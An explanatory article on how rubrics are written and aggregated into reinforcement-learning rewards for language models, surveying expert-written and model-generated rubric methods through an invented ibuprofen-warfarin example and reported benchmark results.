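# Rubrics for training language models on open-ended tasks: how criteria are written and whether they should encode dependencies

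## What a rubric is and how it becomes a training reward

A rubric is a set of explicit, weighted criteria for judging answers to one task or a family of tasks. The idea comes from education, where teachers use rubrics to mark essays consistently. In work on large language models, a rubric is usually a checklist for a single question. A judge, usually another language model but sometimes a person, reads an answer and marks each item as met, partly met or unmet. A formula then combines the marks into one score, which can be used to rank models on a benchmark or as the reward in reinforcement learning. In this stage of training, a model writes answers, each answer receives a score, and an algorithm makes the higher-scoring answers more likely.

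The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines rubrics by four properties: the criteria are in plain language, explicitly organised, divided into mutually independent units, and separately verifiable by a judge. The assumption of independence often fails. The survey also sorts rubrics by how finely they divide the judgment. A holistic rubric yields one overall verdict, an analytic rubric rates several dimensions such as accuracy and clarity, and an atomic rubric consists of small yes-or-no statements. Checklists for training are mostly atomic.

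### Why open-ended answers need a rubric

In mathematics and programming, a short program can compute the reward by comparing the final answer with a known solution or running the model's code against tests. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Wolfe, in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, attributes much of the recent progress in reasoning models to RLVR, because a fixed rule is harder to exploit during training than a learned score.

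No such program exists for a question like whether two medicines are safe together. Good answers differ in wording, length and order, so comparing responses with a reference answer would reject many of them. An answer can also identify the danger but give the wrong reason for it, or be entirely accurate but not help the person who asked.

The older solution is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People pick the better answer in each pair, and developers train a reward model to predict their choices. This works in any domain where people can choose between answers, but Wolfe lists several drawbacks. It requires many comparisons, and the reward model can learn to reward incidental features such as length and formatting. Developers also lose fine control over what they are rewarding, because each preference label combines every aspect of quality into one choice.

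With a rubric, the developer states the aspects of quality openly, and the judge only has to answer a narrow question about each. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, name interpretability and control among the main reasons for using rubrics, because anyone can see which criteria an answer failed and a developer can add or reweight a criterion directly. The weak point is the judge. A unit test gives the same verdict every time, while a language model may favour long answers or answers in its own style, and it struggles to grade questions it could not answer itself. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that rubrics extend training beyond checkable domains but make it depend strongly on the judge's quality.

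### A rubric for a question about ibuprofen and warfarin

One small example will serve throughout. A user asks whether ibuprofen, a common painkiller, may be taken with warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting. The rubric has five criteria:

| Label | Criterion: the answer… | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| c1 | says the combination raises bleeding risk | 5 |
| c2 | explains why | 3 |
| c3 | lists warning signs of bleeding | 2 |
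| c4 | gives a specific dose | 0 (a condition only) |
| c5 | fails to advise asking a clinician | −4 |

The example, including its weights, is invented and is not a guide to treatment. Criterion c5 describes a fault, so its negative weight penalizes an answer when the judge marks the criterion as met. Criterion c4 has weight zero because giving a dose is neither good nor bad in itself here. The rubric still records whether an answer gives a dose because that may affect how other criteria should count.

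### One training step

The step begins when the policy, the model in training, receives the question as its prompt and writes several answers. The answers differ because the policy picks each word partly at random. One may be a blunt warning, another a long explanation, and a third a dosing table.

The judge then reads one answer against one criterion and returns a score between 0 and 1. Some systems ask for a yes or no, while others use the probability that the judge assigns to "yes", which keeps some of the judge's uncertainty. With five criteria and sixteen answers, one prompt requires eighty judgments, but these can be inexpensive. *Autorubric* (2026) reports that judging cost roughly $12 for 50 training steps in a small run on 402 prompts with about 7.4 criteria each.

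Next the scores have to become a single number, because the training algorithm accepts only one reward per answer. The usual method is flat aggregation, a weighted sum that ignores any relations among the criteria. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, write it in this form:

reward = sum of (weight × score) ÷ sum of the positive weights

If s1 to s5 are the judge's scores, the ibuprofen rubric gives:

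reward = (5·s1 + 3·s2 + 2·s3 + 0·s4 − 4·s5) ÷ 10

The highest possible reward is 1 and the lowest is −0.4. Criterion c4 does not affect the reward because flat aggregation uses only points and cannot use conditions.

The last part of the step is the update. Most of the work discussed here uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO compares each answer with the others that the policy wrote for the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from the answer's own reward and divides by the group's standard deviation:

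advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose four answers earn 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.21, so the advantages are about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer gets that answer's advantage. The algorithm raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. It limits how far one update can move these probabilities, and it adds a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network of similar size to estimate how good an answer should have been. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves memory but requires many samples per prompt.

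Because rewards are compared within the group, every advantage is zero when all the answers earn the same reward, and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) therefore says a reward function should produce some variance whenever answers differ in quality. Rubrics do this fairly well, since a checklist has many possible rewards and a pass-or-fail check has only two. The four criteria with non-zero weights in the ibuprofen example allow sixteen patterns of yes and no, but only thirteen distinct rewards because some patterns add up to the same total. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) count such ties among the drawbacks of adding points.

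GRPO's normalisation also makes some differences between published formulas less important. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides by the sum of the weights' absolute values and gives credit for each fault that an answer avoids. On the ibuprofen rubric, that reward would run from 0 to 1 instead of −0.4 to 1. For any one prompt, it is the flat reward scaled and shifted, which for this rubric means (10 × flat reward + 4) / 14. Subtracting the mean removes the shift and dividing by the standard deviation removes the scaling, so GRPO computes the same advantages either way. The choice matters more when rewards enter training without this normalisation, or when someone compares average scores across prompts.

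Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, point out that a criterion's real influence is its weight multiplied by the gap between the judge's average score for answers that meet it and for answers that do not. If the gap is 0.9 for c1, which is easy to spot, and 0.45 for c2, where the judge is often unsure what counts as an explanation, the nominal weights of 5 and 3 behave like 4.5 and 1.35. In one of their main tests, with Mistral-7B as the judge and true labels available for the correction, equalising the gaps reduced the share of answer groups ranked entirely correctly from 75.3% to 70.3%. This happened partly because dividing by a small gap also magnifies the judge's noise on that criterion.

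### Rubrics as Rewards

The main reference for this procedure is *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), from the data company Scale AI. They collected about 20,000 medical questions and 20,000 science questions from public sources, each with a reference answer. OpenAI language models used the reference answer to write a rubric for each question, with 7.5 criteria on average. The policy, a small open model called Qwen2.5-7B, wrote sixteen answers per prompt. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers, and GRPO updated the policy.

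The researchers tried two ways of combining the scores. In explicit aggregation, the judge marks each criterion separately and the marks are combined in a weighted sum. The weights are 1.0 for criteria labelled essential, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.8 for avoiding a pitfall. In implicit aggregation, the judge sees the question, the answer and the entire rubric, and gives an overall rating from 1 to 10, which the researchers rescale to between 0 and 1.

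Verifiable rewards are a special case of rubric rewards. If a rubric has one criterion, "the final answer matches the known solution", with weight 1, and a program judges it, the formula returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, which is the RLVR reward. Rubrics generalise this by allowing more criteria, unequal weights, and judgments that no program can make.

The comparison used two benchmarks. HealthBench-1k contains 1,000 health conversations from HealthBench, which grades answers against rubrics written by physicians. GPQA-Diamond contains difficult multiple-choice science questions. In the baselines, the judge rated each answer from 1 to 10 without a rubric, either with or without seeing the reference answer.

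| Source of the reward | HealthBench-1k | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.082 | 0.303 |
| Overall rating, no rubric | 0.249 | 0.341 |
| Overall rating against a reference answer | 0.316 | 0.378 |
| Same generic rubric for every question, explicit | 0.247 | 0.349 |
| Rubric by o3-mini, explicit | 0.256 | 0.333 |
| Rubric by GPT-4o, explicit | 0.298 | 0.303 |
| Rubric by o3-mini, implicit | 0.311 | 0.386 |
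| Rubric by GPT-4o, implicit | 0.319 | 0.366 |

The best rubric method beat the bare rating by a relative 28% on HealthBench-1k and 13% on GPQA-Diamond. In a revised version of the paper, the best gains are 31% and 7%.

The medical result is the more convincing of the two. On GPQA-Diamond, the best method's scores had a standard deviation of 0.041 across four runs, nearly as large as its lead over the bare rating, and the explicit sum with GPT-4o's rubrics only matched the untrained base model. The medical gain may partly reflect the similarity between training and test, since HealthBench also grades with rubrics. The reference answers may also account for much of the benefit. A judge that only compared each answer with the reference scored almost as high as the best rubric method on HealthBench-1k, and the models that wrote the rubrics had seen the same references.

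The gap between the explicit and implicit rows matters most for deciding how to combine criteria. With the same rubrics, the judge's overall rating produced a better policy than the weighted sum in all four comparisons. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that a judge can weigh the criteria differently for each question, whereas hand-set weights stay fixed. Another possible explanation is that a judge who sees the full list notices when one criterion bears on another. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, since the two methods also differ in the number of judge calls and the scale of the rating. The overall rating also cannot be traced back to particular criteria, and that traceability was a main reason for writing a rubric.

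Further tests varied the rubrics while still having a judge give one overall rating. Training on a fixed generic rubric gave a HealthBench-1k score of 0.290, against 0.372 for full rubrics specific to each question. Keeping only the essential criteria gave 0.356. Removing the weights (0.376) or the pitfalls (0.384) raised the score only slightly. So the content of the criteria mattered far more than their weights, at least when a judge combined them. Weights may well matter more in an explicit sum, where nothing else distinguishes vital criteria from trivial ones.

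Rubrics also helped some weaker judges. With Qwen-7B-Instruct as the judge, the trained policy scored 26.7% when the judge used rubrics and 22.0% when it gave ratings without them. With GPT-4o-mini, the scores were 27.9% and 25.3%. But rubrics made almost no difference with the 14-billion-parameter Qwen judge (25.0% against 24.9%).

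## Criteria written by human experts

The *Rubrics as Rewards* experiments used criteria written by language models. Having subject experts write criteria costs more, and most of the large expert-written collections are benchmarks rather than training sets.

HealthBench is the main example. Chen and colleagues report that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for its 5,000 medical conversations. Some criteria add points and others subtract them, as in the ibuprofen rubric.

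*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides rubrics for "deep research" agents, which search the web in many steps and return a long report. *PLawBench* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) covers advising clients, analysing cases and drafting court documents in Chinese legal practice.

| Collection | Who wrote the criteria | Tasks | Criteria | Criteria per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
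| HealthBench | 262 physicians | 5,000 conversations | 48,562 | about 10 |
| ResearchRubrics | People with a strong STEM background | 101 questions | 2,593 | about 26 |
| PLawBench | 39 lawyers and law doctoral students | 850 questions | about 12,500 | about 15 |

### Drafting, weighting and review

The word "expert" covers people with different qualifications. All 39 PLawBench annotators had passed China's national legal qualification examination. The ResearchRubrics writers were skilled at designing tasks and only took on topics they knew, but they were not specialists in the subject of each prompt. A generalist can see that a report on a medical treatment should mention side effects even if the user did not ask about them, but may not know which rare side effect a specialist would look for.

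Sharma and colleagues divided the work among three people. The first drafted a prompt and its criteria. The second gave feedback, and the two revised the draft until the second approved it. The third then reviewed it independently and made final adjustments. The drafting did not involve a language model, because people who only correct a model's list may anchor on it and overlook missing criteria.

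The PLawBench experts first set out how a lawyer should reason in each type of task and then wrote criteria for each case. In the consultation tasks, the client's story is written to leave out important facts, and each criterion names one missing fact that the model should ask about. For example, a client may claim to have been "defrauded" when the events do not amount to fraud in criminal law. To lead the checking, Shi and colleagues picked the 17 annotators whose work best matched their requirements.

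They also give an example of what such specific criteria add. A couple had divorced on paper, kept living together and then disputed lottery winnings. Without a rubric, a judge gave one model's analysis of the case 76.5 points out of 80. With the rubric, the score was 49, because the analysis left out the motive for the divorce, a step in the reasoning and a relevant statute. The researchers chose this single case as an illustration, so it does not show how often a rubric changes the score this much.

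Experts can write criteria before or after they see a model's answers. In *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues, 2026), native speakers of Egyptian and Iraqi Arabic wrote the positive criteria from their own ideal answer before any of the tested models had responded, then added negative criteria to match the mistakes they found in each response. This makes the penalties precise, but it only works for a fixed set of answers. In training, the policy makes new mistakes as it writes new answers at every step, so the experts have to anticipate faults, as in c5, or keep updating the rubric.

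Sharma and colleagues weighted criteria on a scale from −5 to 5, with a description for each level. A weight of 4 or 5 means that an answer without this content is fundamentally flawed, and a weight of 1 marks a nice-to-have detail. A weight of −4 or −5 marks an error bad enough to make the answer harmful or its reasoning invalid. They call criteria at both extremes mandatory, but the final score is the same weighted sum as in the ibuprofen example, so these criteria only affect the score more than others. An answer that misses a criterion worth 5 can make up for it with five details worth 1 each.

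### Agreement between experts and the judge

To check whether a model judge applies the criteria as the experts intended, researchers have the judge and the experts mark the same answers, then compare the marks.

Macro F1 is a common measure of how well a judge's verdicts match an expert's. For the verdict "met", precision is the share of the judge's "met" marks that the expert agrees with, and recall is the share of the expert's "met" marks that the judge also gives. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each verdict, so a rare verdict counts as much as a common one. With two verdicts, a judge that marked everything as "met" would score below 0.5.

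Sharma and colleagues cite a macro F1 of 0.709 for agreement between the model judge and physicians on HealthBench. For their own benchmark, nine experts marked 303 reports, and three model judges scored between 0.72 and 0.76 against the experts when verdicts were limited to met and unmet. The two benchmarks use different criteria and judges, so the small difference does not show that one has clearer rubrics. Sharma and colleagues report that agreement between models and experts is still at least 12 to 17 percentage points below the best agreement between people.

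When the judge could also choose "partly met", agreement dropped to between 0.53 and 0.57. Some of this drop comes from the measure itself, since there are more ways to disagree with three verdicts. In training, giving half marks for "partly met" creates more distinct rewards within a group of answers, which GRPO needs, but the judge is less reliable at making these finer distinctions.

The wording of the criteria also affected agreement. Adding a few short examples to each criterion raised two-way agreement by one to three points. Having a language model expand and rephrase the criteria lowered agreement to between 0.51 and 0.56. Sharma and colleagues suspect that the rewriting changed their meaning and emphasis.

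For PLawBench, three legal experts graded each response in a sample of at least 10% of the questions, and Shi and colleagues calculated how closely each model judge's scores correlated with the experts' scores. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's correlation was 0.81 on case analysis, 0.72 on drafting and 0.86 on consultation. GPT-5.1 did about as well on the first two but reached only 0.47 on consultation. A judge that agrees closely with experts on one type of expert rubric may therefore agree much less on another, even within the same profession.

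Judges have particular trouble with knowledge that experts take for granted. In the Arabic study, Abdoli and colleagues found that automated grading failed mainly on implicit cultural reasoning, where grading required a native speaker's understanding rather than a search for particular words. Four of the five judges were also too lenient, by an average of 2.0 to 6.6 percentage points.

### The usual authoring rules

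Rules for writing criteria try to prevent such problems. Abdoli and colleagues gave their writers six, which overlap and come down to four:

- Each criterion covers one requirement.
- No two criteria reward or penalize the same thing.
- Together, the criteria are complete: an answer that meets all the positive ones and none of the negative ones is really a good answer.
- The judge can decide from the criterion and the answer alone, without searching for facts.

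To follow the last rule, the writer puts the fact into the criterion. "Mentions the capital of Canada" becomes "Mentions that the capital of Canada is Ottawa."

In the ibuprofen rubric, the criterion "Correctly explains the interaction, lists the main warning signs and is safe" would break all four rules.

| Rule | Problem | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| One requirement | An answer may explain the interaction but list no warning signs, so neither "met" nor "unmet" fits | Split the criterion into three |
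| Judgeable from the text | The judge has to know which explanation is correct and which signs are the main ones | Write out the explanation (warfarin slows clotting, while ibuprofen impairs platelets and can cause stomach bleeding) and list the accepted signs |
| No overlap | "Is safe" repeats the bleeding warning in c1 and the advice in c5, so an answer loses points twice for one omission | Delete "is safe" |
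| Completeness | The rubric now has no penalty for other dangerous advice | Add a negative criterion: "Tells the user to stop taking warfarin" |

The repaired explanation and list of signs would replace c2 and c3, since keeping both versions would create a new overlap.

### Where the rules conflict

A closed list of accepted signs makes judging easier, but it can omit correct answers. If the list contains only black stools, blood in the urine and unusual bruising, an answer that mentions unusually heavy periods gets no credit for a correct point. The short examples in ResearchRubrics leave the list open, so the judge needs to know enough to recognise other correct answers.

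A more serious conflict arises when writers split a requirement into parts. In the original rubric, c2 reads "explains why", and the "why" refers to the bleeding risk in c1. The repaired c2 describes what each drug does to the blood, so a judge can mark it without looking at c1, but this change also removes the link between the two criteria.

An answer could call the two medicines safe together but correctly describe how each affects bleeding, list the warning signs and recommend asking a clinician. It would miss c1 but earn 3 points for the explanation and 2 for the signs, giving a reward of 0.5. A short answer that only warns about the bleeding risk and recommends asking a clinician would earn 5 points for c1 and get the same reward, even though the first answer could lead someone to take a dangerous combination.

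The writer could merge c1 and c2 into a single criterion, "warns of bleeding and explains why". The dangerous answer would then get no points for its explanation, but the short warning would also get none, even though its most important statement is right. The expert probably means that the warning should earn points on its own and the explanation only when the warning is present. A plain sum of points can't express this with either the split or the merged criteria.

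Conditions disappear in the same way. An expert might want any answer that gives a dose to tell the user to check with a clinician first. After splitting, one criterion records the dose and another records the missing advice, as c4 and c5 do, but the condition linking them is lost. The scoring formula in ResearchRubrics cannot represent such a link, so its reviewers could improve the wording and weights but had no links to check.

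PLawBench makes an exception to flat scoring. In its more complicated cases, a response gets credit for its reasoning only if the steps follow the correct logical order. Shi and colleagues report that scores fell on these tasks, with top models such as Gemini and GPT-5 losing more than 6 to 8 points on the reasoning part. They conclude that the models' legal reasoning is fragile. The drop may also come partly from the scoring, since a rule about order can only withhold credit. To show that the stricter scores are more accurate, one would have to compare both kinds of score with an expert's overall opinion of the same answers. Some other benchmarks keep part of the structure by arranging criteria in a tree, as PaperBench does for replicating research papers.

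### Time and cost

ResearchRubrics took more than 2,800 hours of work, or about 28 hours per prompt. The PLawBench experts needed about three hours per question. Both figures include writing the prompts as well as the criteria, and the PLawBench figure also includes writing the reference answers.

Chen and colleagues consider cost the fundamental limit of expert-written rubrics, and it is a much bigger problem for training than for benchmarks. Even at three hours per question, writing rubrics for the medical training set in *Rubrics as Rewards* would take experts about 60,000 hours, or roughly thirty years of full-time work for one person. In one cheaper arrangement from Chen and colleagues' survey, a model drafts the rubrics and experts correct them once. In another, experts write general criteria that a model can adapt.

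### APTER: general criteria fitted to each question

For *APTER* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), practising physicians wrote 50 general criteria for medical questions, grouped under 10 capabilities, and doctoral students wrote 103 for mathematics, grouped under 24. Each criterion has a permanent identifier, a definition of its scope and an example. In a second review, the criteria were checked for gaps and overlaps, and to confirm that each could be turned into a yes-or-no test for a particular question.

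For each new question, a model selects the relevant criteria. Other models then turn these criteria into specific, weighted tests, merge their proposed tests, check them for clarity and redundancy, and revise them. For the ibuprofen question, a general criterion about handling safety constraints might become c1. Experts do not have to write a rubric for each question, and the models do not need a reference answer.

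Experts still look at samples. When they disagree with the judge, they decide whether the mistake is in the policy's answer, the judge's verdict, the rubric for that question or the general criterion behind it. They can change the general criteria between training runs but not during one.

The identifiers also help to find recurring weaknesses, because they show when seemingly unrelated failures on different questions fall under the same general criterion. If the policy keeps failing one criterion, APTER pauses reinforcement learning, trains the policy on good answers that a stronger model wrote to address this weakness, and then resumes.

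Wang and colleagues trained three Qwen models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models' HealthBench scores rose from 32.0 to 49.9, from 44.9 to 60.3 and from 54.3 to 70.7. The researchers chose when to stop training by testing on 500 of the 5,000 HealthBench conversations used for these scores, which may have raised them slightly. On two multiple-choice medical exams, five of the six gains were below 1.5 points. The models' average scores across four mathematics benchmarks rose by 6 to 16 points.

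These comparisons are with the untrained models, so they do not show how much the experts' criteria contributed. For that, Wang and colleagues ran smaller tests on Qwen3-8B, with the same 500 conversations for the medical scores:

| Rubrics used for the reward | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | OlympiadBench | HealthBench (500) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing rubrics for each question, no expert framework | 89.7 | 33.0 | 57.6 | 47.3 |
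| The same generic criteria for every question | 87.6 | 39.3 | 57.8 | 47.8 |
| APTER rubrics before checking and revision | 86.9 | 36.7 | 56.1 | 48.2 |
| Finished APTER rubrics | 90.9 | 41.6 | 59.0 | 50.5 |
| Finished rubrics plus targeted training | 91.3 | 44.6 | 61.9 | 53.5 |

APTER's finished rubrics did better on all four benchmarks than the rubrics made without an expert framework. But those other rubrics came from existing datasets and did not receive APTER's checking and revision. Before that stage, APTER's rubrics did worse than the others on MATH500 and OlympiadBench and less than one point better on HealthBench. Much of the advantage may therefore come from the revision, which might improve the other rubrics just as much. A fair test of the experts' contribution would revise both sets in the same way.

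APTER's hierarchy organises the criteria but does not affect how their scores combine. The reward is still a weighted average, so the answer that calls ibuprofen and warfarin safe together would keep its points for the explanation.

### A reward from about 100 expert judgments

*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) needed even less of the experts' time. The team works at the investment company Vanguard, and its model rewrites a user's question so that a search system finds better documents.

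They wanted a dense reward, meaning one with many possible values. With a reward of only 0 or 1, whole groups of answers often tie. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of such a tie in a group of eight is:

p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸

For a hard question with p = 0.1, that is about 43%. The policy therefore often learns nothing from the questions it finds hardest.

Experts graded about 100 rewritten questions from 0 to 2 and explained their grades. The researchers turned the explanations into four criteria: the rewrite keeps the user's meaning (weight 0.35), keeps important names and other entities (0.25), is specific (0.25) and is well-formed (0.15). A language model scores each criterion from 0 to 2. Before training, the researchers checked the model's scores against the experts' grades for the same rewrites. The final reward combines the rubric score, which makes up 15%, 30% or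 45% of the total, with a graded measure of how well the search worked.

The test used Qwen3-1.7B and Natural Questions, a public collection of search questions. Recall@3 is the percentage of questions for which one of the first three results contains the answer.

| Method | Groups with differing rewards | Recall@3 |
|---|---|---|
| Original question, no rewriting | – | 71.9 |
| Training with a 0-or-1 search reward | 6.5% | 68.0 |
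| Training with a graded search reward | 41.4% | 71.9 |
| Graded search reward plus rubric (15% share) | 44.6% | 74.0 |

The graded search measure accounts for nearly all of the increase in useful groups, but it only brought results back to their level without rewriting. The rubric added few useful groups but still raised recall by two points, so it seems to have helped mainly by favouring better rewrites. The other two shares gave similar results, at 73.6 and 73.9. Two judges not used in training also rated the final answers slightly higher when the reward included the rubric.

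The study provides less evidence about its intended use in finance. Natural Questions has known answers, and the search half of the reward depends on them, so the study did not test a domain where answers can't be checked. The main comparison also does not include a rubric that a model wrote without expert help, so the two-point difference may come from having any sensible rubric rather than from the experts' judgments.

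The rubric half of the reward is again a plain sum, so a rewrite that loses the user's meaning but gets full marks on the other three criteria still scores 0.65 out of 1. The search half guards against this with a simple word-matching check, which can reduce its credit by up to 60% when a rewrite drops too many of the original question's words and names.

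## Criteria written by language models

A language model can write a rubric in seconds, so developers who need rubrics for tens of thousands of questions usually have a model write them. The quality of the criteria depends partly on the model and partly on what it is given besides the question. A model given only the question has to guess what a good answer contains and which mistakes other answers make. Developers can also supply finished answers, expert rubrics for similar questions, or drafts from other models, each of which improves some criteria and distorts others.

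### The question alone

The simplest method is to ask a model for the criteria in a single request. In *RubricRAG*, Dhole and Agichtein (2026) asked the open model Qwen3-14B to act as a physician and write criteria for health questions from HealthBench. The prompt called for positive and negative criteria, each with a whole number of points to show its importance, in a fixed, machine-readable format. Smaller models in the same family often got the format wrong.

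In one of the questions, someone in labour at a rural health post without a surgery unit asks what to do if there are complications. The physicians' rubric has 14 detailed criteria. For example, it rewards naming particular complications such as cord prolapse, and penalizes suggesting manoeuvres that people in labour cannot perform on themselves. Qwen3-14B wrote ten shorter criteria, such as recommending an immediate transfer and acknowledging uncertainty. These are sensible, but most would fit almost any emergency during a birth. In *RubricHub*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use the term "rubric drift" for this failure, in which a model without an answer to look at writes criteria that are generic, made up or unrelated to what answers contain.

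A more basic fault is that five of the ten criteria describe good behaviour but carry negative points. An answer that "does not downplay the urgency of complications", for instance, loses 4 points. The positive points add up to 17 and the negative points to −17, so an answer that did everything right would score 0. Such sign errors may be common in this set-up. A judge gave physicians' answers an average score of −0.035 under the question-only rubrics, compared with 0.366 under the physicians' own rubrics.

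### A reference answer or sample answers

The second method adds one or more finished answers to the request. *Rubrics as Rewards*, by Gunjal and colleagues, uses reference answers this way, as does the first stage of Li and colleagues' method. The model receives the question, a reference answer and a set of rules for good criteria. It writes 3 to 25 criteria, each with a short title, a description and a weight from 0 to 10. It is instructed to use the reference as context and not to copy its content.

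The typical failure is that the criteria fit the reference answer too closely. Li and colleagues' instructions ask for criteria that enforce formatting patterns from the reference that the question does not mention. If the reference uses a table, the rubric may require one, and an equally good answer in plain paragraphs loses points. A factual mistake in the reference can also become a requirement.

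*Rubricon*, by Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues at the company Handshake AI (2026), shows how much the extra material helps. Among other systems, they tested QSRG, a version of Qwen3-30B-A3B that other researchers had trained to write rubrics. They ran it once with the question alone, and once with sample answers and any reference material that the benchmark provided. GPT-5 mini then judged eight answers to each question, each from a different model, against the generated rubric and against an expert's rubric.

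The measure was Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rubrics put the answers in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. Rank correlation is close to what training requires, since GRPO also compares answers to the same question.

| Benchmark | Questions | Question alone | With answers and reference material |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 1,704 | 0.172 | 0.279 |
| PRBench (finance and law) | 656 | 0.226 | 0.353 |
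| ACE (consumer advice) | 80 | 0.225 | 0.301 |
| ProfBench (finance, consulting and physics) | 28 | 0.361 | 0.267 |

The extra material improved the correlations on three of the four benchmarks. The drop on ProfBench may be due to chance, because that benchmark has so few questions that the standard errors are 0.07 to 0.08. Even the improved correlations are low. The two best methods in the comparison, which also refine their first drafts, reached only 0.365 and 0.388 on HealthBench.

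### Preferred and rejected answers

*OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the model a question with two answers, labelled better and worse, and asks for criteria that explain the preference. The paper calls this contrastive rubric generation, and uses two answers because a single good answer does not show which of its features make it good. The model writes "hard rules", which are explicit requirements in the question, and "principles", which are more general qualities such as sound reasoning.

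One of their examples asks for the negative form of "I was delighted to hear from you." The preferred answer is "I was not delighted to hear from you", and the rejected one is "I did not hear from you." Both satisfy the hard rule that the answer must put the sentence in the negative, so this rule cannot distinguish them. Comparing the two answers leads to two principles: the answer should preserve the original meaning except for the negation, and it should keep the sentence's structure. The rejected answer breaks both, because it drops "delighted" and says the speaker did not hear from the person.

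The pairs came from several public collections, some of which already contained ratings of the answers. For the science and medical questions, Liu and colleagues had several models write answers, ranked them with two existing reward models, and paired the best with the worst. After writing a rubric, the model used it to judge the same pair, and the researchers kept the rubric only if the verdict matched the label. The finished collection covers about 35,700 questions.

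Liu and colleagues used it to train two copies of Qwen3-8B, one to write rubrics and one to judge pairs of answers with them. Together, these models averaged 70.1 across a set of reward-model benchmarks, compared with 57.7 for the untrained Qwen3-8B performing the same two steps. Training changed the judge as well as the rubric writer, so the difference does not measure the improvement in the rubrics alone.

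In one test, the task was to describe a character in fewer than two paragraphs. Liu and colleagues' judge rejected an answer that broke this limit, while two other reward models chose it. The judge treated the limit as decisive and compared writing quality only afterwards. It could do this because it reads the whole rubric and picks a winner without adding up points. In a weighted sum, good writing could have made up for breaking the limit.

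Contrastive generation can only find differences between the two answers in a pair. If both leave out something important, the comparison doesn't prompt the model to write a criterion about it. If the better answer happens to be shorter, the model may write a criterion that favours short answers. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their rubrics may reflect biases in the models and preference data. This is a particular concern for the science and medical questions, where reward models chose the pairs, because the criteria can reproduce the reward models' biases, such as favouring long answers.

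The trained rubric writer is also given only the question when in use, so it has to predict which contrasts would matter. In Tkachenko and colleagues' comparison, its rubrics correlated only weakly (0.119) with the physicians' rubrics on HealthBench.

### The ibuprofen question with and without a pair

The ibuprofen question shows how the evidence changes the criteria. Suppose the preferred answer, about 60 words long, warns that taking ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of bleeding, explains why, and advises asking a clinician. The rejected answer, about 200 words long, says a short course of ibuprofen is fine, gives a dose, and never mentions a clinician. Neither answer lists warning signs.

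The two rubrics below are invented, like the rest of the example, but they contain faults typical of each method. The numbers in brackets are weights.

| Subject | Criterion from the question alone | Criterion from the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Risk (c1) | States clearly whether the two can be taken together (5) | Says the combination raises bleeding risk (5) |
| Reason (c2) | – | Explains how each drug affects bleeding (3) |
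| Warning signs (c3) | Mentions possible side effects (3) | – |
| Dose (c4) | – | Does not give a dose (2) |
| Clinician (c5) | Recommends asking a healthcare professional (4) | Advises asking a clinician (4) |
| Style | Uses plain language (1) | Is shorter than 100 words (1) |

The dangerous answer from the previous section calls the two medicines safe together but gets the explanation, warning signs and advice to ask a clinician right. If it uses plain language, it earns all 13 points from the question-only rubric, because it does state clearly whether the two can be taken together. The preferred answer also earns all 13, so training would not favour either.

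The rubric from the pair gives the preferred answer all 15 points. The dangerous answer, if it is longer than 100 words, still earns 9 points, for a reward of 0.6, partly because it gets the points for its explanation.

Using the pair also introduces new problems into the rubric. The pair contains no evidence about warning signs, so the rubric has no criterion for them. The rejected answer gives a dose and doesn't mention a clinician, so one pair cannot show whether giving a dose is wrong in itself or only without advice to consult one. The model has made giving a dose a separate fault. A 150-word answer that warns of bleeding, explains it, lists the signs, gives a dose and tells the user to confirm it with a clinician would get 12 points out of 15. The preferred answer would score higher, although many people would find the longer answer more useful.

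### Rubrics from similar questions

Dhole's own method, RubricRAG, gives the model rubrics that experts wrote for similar questions. An embedding model turns each question into a list of numbers, so that questions with similar meanings get similar numbers. A program uses these numbers to search a collection of questions with human-written rubrics for the closest matches to the new one. Qwen3-14B then receives the matching questions and their rubrics as examples and writes a rubric for the new question. Dhole used 20 examples for each HealthBench question and five for each ResearchRubrics question.

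For the question about labour, this produced 12 criteria with more practical detail. They covered monitoring the mother and baby, preparing for transport and working with local emergency services. One criterion had the wrong sign, compared with five in the question-only rubric, probably because the examples showed how physicians use negative points.

The typical failure is repetition. One criterion rewards an answer for urging a transfer to a better-equipped facility, and another penalizes it for not doing so, so the rubric counts the same advice twice. The physicians' rubric for this question has similar overlaps, so the model may have learned this from its examples. Criteria can also carry over from questions that are too different. One of the 12 criteria calls for a birth plan with emergency contacts and a transport plan, which is late advice for someone already in labour.

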